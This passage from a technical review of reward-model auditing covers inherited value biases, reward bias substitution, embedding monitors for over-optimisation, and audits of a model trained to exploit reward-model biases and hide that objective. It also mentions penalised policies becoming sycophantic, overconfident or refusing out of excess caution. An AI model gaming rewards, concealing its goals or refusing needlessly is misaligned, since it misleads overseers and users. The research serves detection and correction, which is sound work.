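Switching off style features raised the loss about 37 times as much per feature as switching off alignment features in the smaller model, and nearly 6 times as much in the larger one. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation rewards presentation as a proxy for quality.

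The last row weakens that conclusion for the larger model. A new adapter without any style features reached almost the same loss, so style features were convenient for fitting the preferences but not necessary. The larger model also kept more than half of the original improvement with both groups switched off, and that remainder must come from features in neither group. Those could include relevance or factual detail, so comparing the two groups doesn't really compare style with substance.

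The adapter also damaged the models badly. The 9B model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.7% to zero, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. An ordinary SimPO version of the same model scored 77.8% in mathematics, so normal training may use different features. The researchers used a version of UltraFeedback annotated by ArmoRM, so the adapter's style preference may reflect the formatting that ArmoRM scores highly rather than the formatting that people prefer.

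### Biases that come from the labeller

AI labellers can add biases that their instructions discourage. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model labelled preferences using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those labels still gave sycophancy a positive coefficient. The researchers also fitted a version in which undesirable behaviours could not have positive coefficients. This constraint requires a reward built from named criteria, because the individual weights of an ordinary reward direction don't correspond to named behaviours.

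The responses can introduce a bias too. Fein and colleagues connect the preference for certain models' writing styles to the model families that dominate open preference datasets.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats any systematic bias in a learned reward as a "statistical footprint of the feedback distribution". This argument applies to a reward model with unlimited data and capacity. Real reward models train on limited data, so the base model can also influence what they value.

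### Scoring every token

An auditor can see that influence by comparing how reward models score every possible one-token answer to a simple question. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten reward models, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the response, a method they call exhaustive token search. The vocabularies contain about 256,000 tokens for models based on Gemma and 128,000 for those based on Llama 3.

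Two of the reward models came from the same developer and used the same preference data, but one was based on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", while the Llama model put "freedom" first. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "blacks" in one and "homosexuals" in the other. The researchers suspect that such words appear mostly in rejected responses in data meant to teach harmlessness. This is plausible because the low scores appear in both models despite their different bases. Removing or relabelling those pairs and retraining would test this explanation.

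To compare complete rankings, the researchers used Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They then used representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience, to test whether other properties of each pair of models, such as whether they share a base, predict τ across all pairs. On its own, the base model accounted for 27% of the variance.

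The base model didn't necessarily cause 27% of the differences. When the regression also included similarity in RewardBench rank, the coefficient was 0.69 for rank similarity and 0.05 for the base model. The two effects are hard to separate because the three highest-ranked models were all based on Gemma and the next six on Llama. The coefficient for rank similarity would also be inflated if the regression included each model's comparison with itself, where τ and rank similarity are both exactly 1.

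### Agency and communion

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the difference more systematically in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They scored words from dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated, rather than the whole vocabulary. One dictionary covers agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends").

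Across ten reward models, those based on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those based on Gemma did. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). They reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as expected if the models were responding to the meaning of the words.

Reversing the question is a useful control because reward models can favour words for reasons other than the values they express. The earlier token search found that many reward models gave higher scores to more common words, even after accounting for how positive the words were. A second dictionary, of moral terms, produced less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher and Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher, but reversing the question did not change these differences. They may therefore reflect familiarity with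 the words rather than moral values.

Llama-based models favour agency only in comparison with Gemma-based ones. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens for the original question, communion words still outnumbered agency words, by an average of 3.67 to 2.33. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

### Finding the same difference in the base models

The ten reward models differ in size, developer and training data as well as in their base model. Christian and colleagues traced the difference further back by measuring the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to the same words before any reward training. They found the same pattern in both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions.

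They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. As with DPO's implicit reward, one can regard model 2 as the result of training model 1 on a reward proportional to log(q/p), where p and q are the probabilities that models 1 and 2 give to a token. This ratio can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore weight it by the average probability:

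score = ½ (p + q) (log q − log p).

If a token's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the log ratio is 1.6 and the score is 0.48. If it rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the log ratio is 6.9, but the score is only 0.0000035.

To check that the score detects a known change in values, they trained Gemma 2 2B to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". Of the eight scores they compared, four, including the weighted score, ranked all ten words highest in the format used for training. In a different format, the weighted score tied for best. It was also close to zero for all the other moral categories. The altered model answered every test question with one of the ten words, so the test shows that the score can detect an extreme change in short answers but leaves open whether it would detect a subtle one.

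In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score, which means it was the token that Llama favoured most relative to Gemma. "Love" had the second lowest score, and the Markdown symbol for bold text had the lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### How much preference data narrows the gap

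Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the Gemma and Llama models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with up to 106,000 pairs from another collection, more data reduced the gap further, and the researchers estimate that closing most of it takes about 100,000 pairs or more.

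That number doesn't apply to other models. Reward models based on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more than Gemma-based ones, and the gap did not close after about 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from other researchers still differed strongly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, their training was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its values.

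The base model still determines much of the result, probably because ordinary preference data contain few pairs that compare freedom with love directly. Adding a small number of such pairs might reduce its influence more efficiently than adding many random ones, though the experiments didn't test this.

### Checking a direction from outside

Token search and data analysis don't depend on a choice of inner product inside the reward model, so an auditor can use them to test a direction found there. For example, an auditor who built a communion direction from longer texts can check whether communion words have larger projections onto it than agency words. If they don't, the direction may represent something else the longer texts shared, such as a warm tone.

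A disagreement could also arise because one-word answers are unusual. Movva and colleagues question whether token search extends to realistic prompts. Christian and colleagues reply that automated searches for high-scoring answers of several tokens produced similar patterns, but those answers are still far from ordinary responses. Scoring complete answers that emphasise independence or relationships would be a better check.

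To test whether a value came from the preference data, the auditor can measure how strongly each training pair differs along the internal direction and correlate this with the named features of the dataset. A strong correlation with a feature that annotators preferred suggests that the value came from that preference. If no feature correlates, the value may have come from the base model, or the text embeddings may have missed the relevant difference.

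The clearest test is to train reward models on every combination of two base models and two datasets, then apply the same edits to the same responses. To put the models on one scale, the auditor should divide each effect by the model's typical reward gap. Suppose an edit that adds agreement with the user has these effects:

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Gemma base | 0.5 | 0.0 |

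Changing the dataset shifts the effect by 0.5 and changing the base model shifts it by 0.1, so relabelling dataset A is the better first step. Repeating each run with another random seed would show whether the 0.1 shift is more than noise.

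## Whether the audit predicts what a trained policy will do

After an audit, developers may relabel data or project out a direction, then train a policy against the corrected reward model. The policy moves towards whatever that model scores highly, including properties that the auditors missed or considered harmless. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where a correction removes one bias and the policy exploits another instead.

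### Reliance on a feature

Suppose an auditor measures several surface features of each response, such as length and confidence, and collects them in a vector F. The linear reliance g is the set of weights for which g·F best approximates the reward r on the audit distribution, in the sense of least squared error:

g = (E[F Fᵀ])⁻¹ E[F r],

where E is the average over the audit responses. These are ordinary regression coefficients, except that the regression has no constant term. To remove feature i, the auditor subtracts g_i F_i from the reward. On the audit distribution, this sets the reliance on feature i to exactly zero and leaves the other reliances unchanged. A test of the correction on the same responses is therefore bound to succeed.

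The reliance can differ on other responses. Lamparth and colleagues simulate a reward that is linear except for an added term in the square of length. The reliance on length is 1.0 when the audit responses are of average length and −1.4 when they are 1.5 standard deviations shorter, where the reward falls as length increases. A correction that subtracts this negative reliance makes the model reward length more. After training, the correction based on the first audit lowers the true reward by 0.10, and the one based on the second raises it by 0.14.

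### Removing length and gaining confidence

Substitution can occur even when the reward is exactly linear and relies on each feature to the same degree in every response. Suppose length and confidence in the starting policy's responses are Gaussian, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is −0.6, so longer responses tend to hedge more. The reward gives both features a weight of 1, and the KL penalty β, which holds the policy near its starting point, is also 1.

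For Gaussian features and a linear reward, the optimal policy has the same variances and correlations as the starting policy. Only the averages move, and each moves by the feature's covariance with the reward, divided by β. For length, this is 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4, and for confidence it is the same. Changing the weight on length gives:

| Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
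|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

Removing length from the reward makes responses shorter than they were before training and more than doubles the rise in confidence. The reward for length had been limiting that rise, because longer responses hedge more. The weight on confidence never changes, so an auditor comparing the reward model before and after the correction would see no new bias. The table also shows that the reward has to keep a weight of 0.6 on length to hold the average length constant.

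With a correlation of +0.6, the same correction would reduce the length shift from 1.6 to 0.6 and the confidence shift from 1.6 to 1.0. So whether removing one bias strengthens another depends on the starting policy as well as the reward model.

### Why audit scores cannot certify a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They ask whether the true reward changed, and whether the average of any spurious feature other than the targeted one changed:

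| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No visible effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Another label, audit-distribution sensitivity, applies when the outcome depends on the audit distribution used to build the correction, as in the simulation with squared length.

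Their main theorem states that no score computed on the audit distribution can always distinguish successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the score can use the true reward of every audit response. The proof keeps the audit responses, both rewards and the correction fixed, and varies only the starting policy. The true reward is a third feature, which could be accuracy, and the reward model gives a weight of 1 to length, confidence and accuracy. With β = 1, removing length has these effects:

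| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every audit score is the same in all four rows because nothing in the audit has changed. The original proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence, rather than the −0.5 in this table, so the correction lowers confidence in that proof. The definition counts any change in another spurious feature as redirection, even a decrease, which is an odd use of the word "substitution". Reversing the sign of the correlation makes confidence rise instead and doesn't affect the argument.

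The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often audit scores are misleading. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models of varying quality. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 when the policy chose the best of several samples and 0.61 after reinforcement learning. Audit scores evidently help predict the outcome, but not well enough to certify a particular correction.

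### What restores the distinction

A second theorem shows that an auditor can distinguish the four outcomes by examining responses from both trained policies and measuring the true reward and the other spurious features. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those quantities define the outcomes. In practice, Lamparth and colleagues recommend a short training run, or choosing the best of many samples, with at least two starting policies from different model families. They also recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, along with the spread of the rewards, because shrinking the rewards has the same effect as raising β.

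The auditor can also estimate the outcome without training if the audit responses come from the starting policy and β is known. To do this, they weight each response by e^(r/β), normalise the weights for each prompt, and compute the averages that the optimal policy would have. The proof excludes this case because its audit responses come from a different distribution.

The method fails under strong optimisation, when the policy concentrates on responses that are rare in the sample. For Gaussian rewards with variance s², the effective size of the weighted sample is a fraction e^(−s²/β²) of its original size. In the length and confidence example, s² is 0.8 for the original reward, so the fraction is 45% at β = 1 and about three in a million at β = 0.25.

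When β is large, the policy changes little and a simpler calculation is enough. Each feature's average moves by approximately 1/β times its covariance with the reward, computed over the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. This holds even if the features are not Gaussian. An auditor can therefore make a first forecast by sampling responses from the starting policy, scoring them, and checking which features rise with the reward.

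### A length penalty in practice

To look for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps. The reward came from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based Skywork-V2 model, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 units per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds. They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions for which the policies also had to state the probability that their answer was right:

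| Measurement | Before training | Penalty 0 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence as a predictor of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended. At the highest setting, the policy also got far more trivia questions wrong while reporting slightly more confidence. Training without a penalty caused neither change, so the penalty was responsible. Sycophancy did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, with confidence replacing length.

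The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do damage that MMLU does not detect, but weaker evidence that the policy exploited confidence instead of length. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that increase came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. Overcorrection would explain most of the increase if the penalty removed text that had helped the policy answer correctly. The researchers did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to more confident responses, or measure whether the penalised policies refused more questions. The 95% interval for accuracy at the highest penalty is also wide, from 0.29 to 0.52.

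In another case, Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of penalty to three other language models with a different reward model. The win rate still fell late in training, and the policies had begun to refuse requests out of excessive caution. They showed these refusals with examples but did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy.

It is also hard to predict which features will move together. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length might therefore encourage flattery, although it did not do so in the GRPO experiment. In another study they cite, sycophancy went with longer text instead. Sycophantic and verbose responses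 occupied nearly the same region of a reward model's embedding space, and training a policy to exploit either bias also increased the other. An auditor should therefore measure how features vary together in the starting policy's responses.

### Published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two length corrections, null-space projection and the curve of reward against length fitted over all prompts. On AlpacaEval, the curve nearly eliminated the overall correlation between reward and length. But among responses to the same prompt, three of the four newer reward models ended with a stronger correlation than before, with longer responses scoring lower. On school mathematics, all four ended with a stronger positive correlation. When AllenAI's reward model chose the best of 64 solutions, its accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

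This shows that a correction can pass its own test and fail in use, but it isn't an example of the theorem. An auditor could have found the problem on a fixed set of responses by computing the correlation within each prompt.

The researchers then surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases. Five showed the true reward falling in at least one setting, including two whose failures appeared only in the retests. Another twelve reported that the trained policy improved, but did not measure enough other features to rule out contaminated success or harmful substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the effect on the true reward. None of the 30 reported enough to certify success or measured the trained policy's confidence.

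Part of this verdict follows from a strict standard. No one can list every spurious feature, and Lamparth and colleagues accept that even a thorough evaluation can rule out substitution only among the features it measures. The more useful finding is that, according to their table, only three of the 30 works tracked another feature of the policy's responses. All three tracked length, and one also tracked refusals.

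### Watching the embeddings during training

If an audit can't predict what the trained policy will do, developers can monitor the reward model's embeddings while the policy trains. Miao and colleagues introduced InfoRM, the reward model with a compressed embedding, for this purpose in 2024. Its network maps each response to a probability distribution over short latent vectors, samples a vector and computes the reward from it. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on how much information the vector carries about the text.

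The first measure of how far over-optimised responses become outliers is the cluster separation index. It is computed by grouping the trained policy's responses into clusters, measuring the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the policy before reinforcement learning, and adding up these distances, weighted by cluster size. A high value means that many responses have moved into regions the earlier policy did not reach.

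A 2025 successor uses the Mahalanobis distance. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the latent vectors before reinforcement learning, the squared distance of a new vector h is

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a response is relative to the normal spread in each direction. Unlike Euclidean distance, it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, because it stays the same under any invertible linear change of them. Miao and colleagues summarise the distances in a score called the Mahalanobis outlier probability, which developers can use to choose training settings or to stop training early. They also penalise the distance in the training objective. Outliers are not a reliable sign of exploitation in standard reward models, so developers have to train a compressed one from the start to use these methods.

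Outliers are a warning sign, but they do not identify the cause. In the length and confidence example, the average D² is 2.0 for the starting policy, 2.8 after training on the original reward and 3.0 after training on the corrected one. The last two are nearly equal, although confidence rose by 0.4 in one case and 1.0 in the other. A policy that gives much better answers may also produce outliers. After an alarm, someone still has to read the responses or measure named features to find out what changed.

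### Recovering planted biases from a finished policy

Another approach is to examine the trained policy and work out which biases it learned to exploit. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, trained it to exploit some of these biases, and taught it not to admit this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three found the hidden objective, which was to do whatever reward models score highly. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour.

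Later researchers have used an open replication based on Llama 3.3 70B. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes the model review its own response after writing it. The adapter's training data contained none of the planted biases. The researchers tested it on responses that did or did not exploit a bias:

| Reviewer | Exploiting responses flagged | Clean responses passed |
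|---|---|---|
| Altered model without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Altered model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary model read the same responses, so its 46.1% measures how much is visible from the text alone. The rest of the improvement probably comes from what the altered model learned about the biases. In some of its reviews, the altered model named the bias, for example a supposed preference for mentioning a country's population in parentheses.

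It is less clear that the adapter reads the hidden states that produced the response. In the best version, the adapter is also active while the model rereads the response, which changes those states. When Dietz and colleagues switched it on only after the response, average accuracy over both kinds of response fell from 96.0% to between 84.8% and 87.3%. They trained each version once and reported the best of two to four review instructions, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

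*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained model with its base model. At many positions in ordinary text, the method subtracts the base model's score for each possible next token from the trained model's score, then counts how often each token is among the largest increases. On models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to roughly a third of the biases. The method is easy to run because it needs only the output scores of both models, but a related token only suggests where to look for a bias and doesn't describe it.

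Such tokens can also reflect the training documents rather than the behaviour the model learned from them. In another test, Kocher and colleagues studied a model trained on synthetic documents about baking and programming. One group of boosted tokens consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the documents' headings. A method could likewise recover a planted bias because the training documents described it, even if the model never showed it in its behaviour.

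These experiments show that a policy can contain recoverable information about the biases it exploits. They do not test the geometry of a reward model, because the 52 biases were fictional and no reward model needed to have them. A closer test would be to plant biases in the preference data, train a reward model on that data, and train a policy against that model. One team could then audit the reward model and another the policy, and the researchers could compare the lists of biases the two teams found.

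### An untested forecast

Nadaf proposes a test of whether an audit can predict a failure before training. The reward-lens library measures how well a set of evaluation probes distinguishes good from bad responses on each dimension of quality, such as correctness or safety. It then computes a distortion index for each dimension, which is high when the probes cover that dimension poorly. The index is based on the theory that a policy will exploit whatever the evaluation fails to measure.

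In the proposed experiment, which Nadaf has not run, researchers would leave one dimension out of the evaluation of a reward model, compute the index, and train a policy against the model. The forecast would succeed if the policy got worse on the dimension with the highest index. A single success would be weak evidence, because the researchers would know from the start which dimension was missing. They would need to repeat the experiment with different dimensions and hide the choice from whoever makes the forecast. The index also depends on the coverage of the probes, so the forecast could succeed without showing that directions in the embedding predict anything.

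No one has yet shown that auditing a reward model's geometry can predict a specific policy failure before training. The closest result is from Huo and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.89 between probe accuracy and policy quality across ten reward models. That correlation concerns overall quality and doesn't indicate which bias a policy will exploit.

To test this convincingly, researchers would record the predicted direction and approximate size of each feature's change before training, then train policies from several starting models and random seeds. The baseline should be the covariance between each feature and the reward across the starting policy's responses. Calculating it requires only scores and measured features, so inspecting the embeddings would be justified only if forecasts based on concept directions were more accurate.
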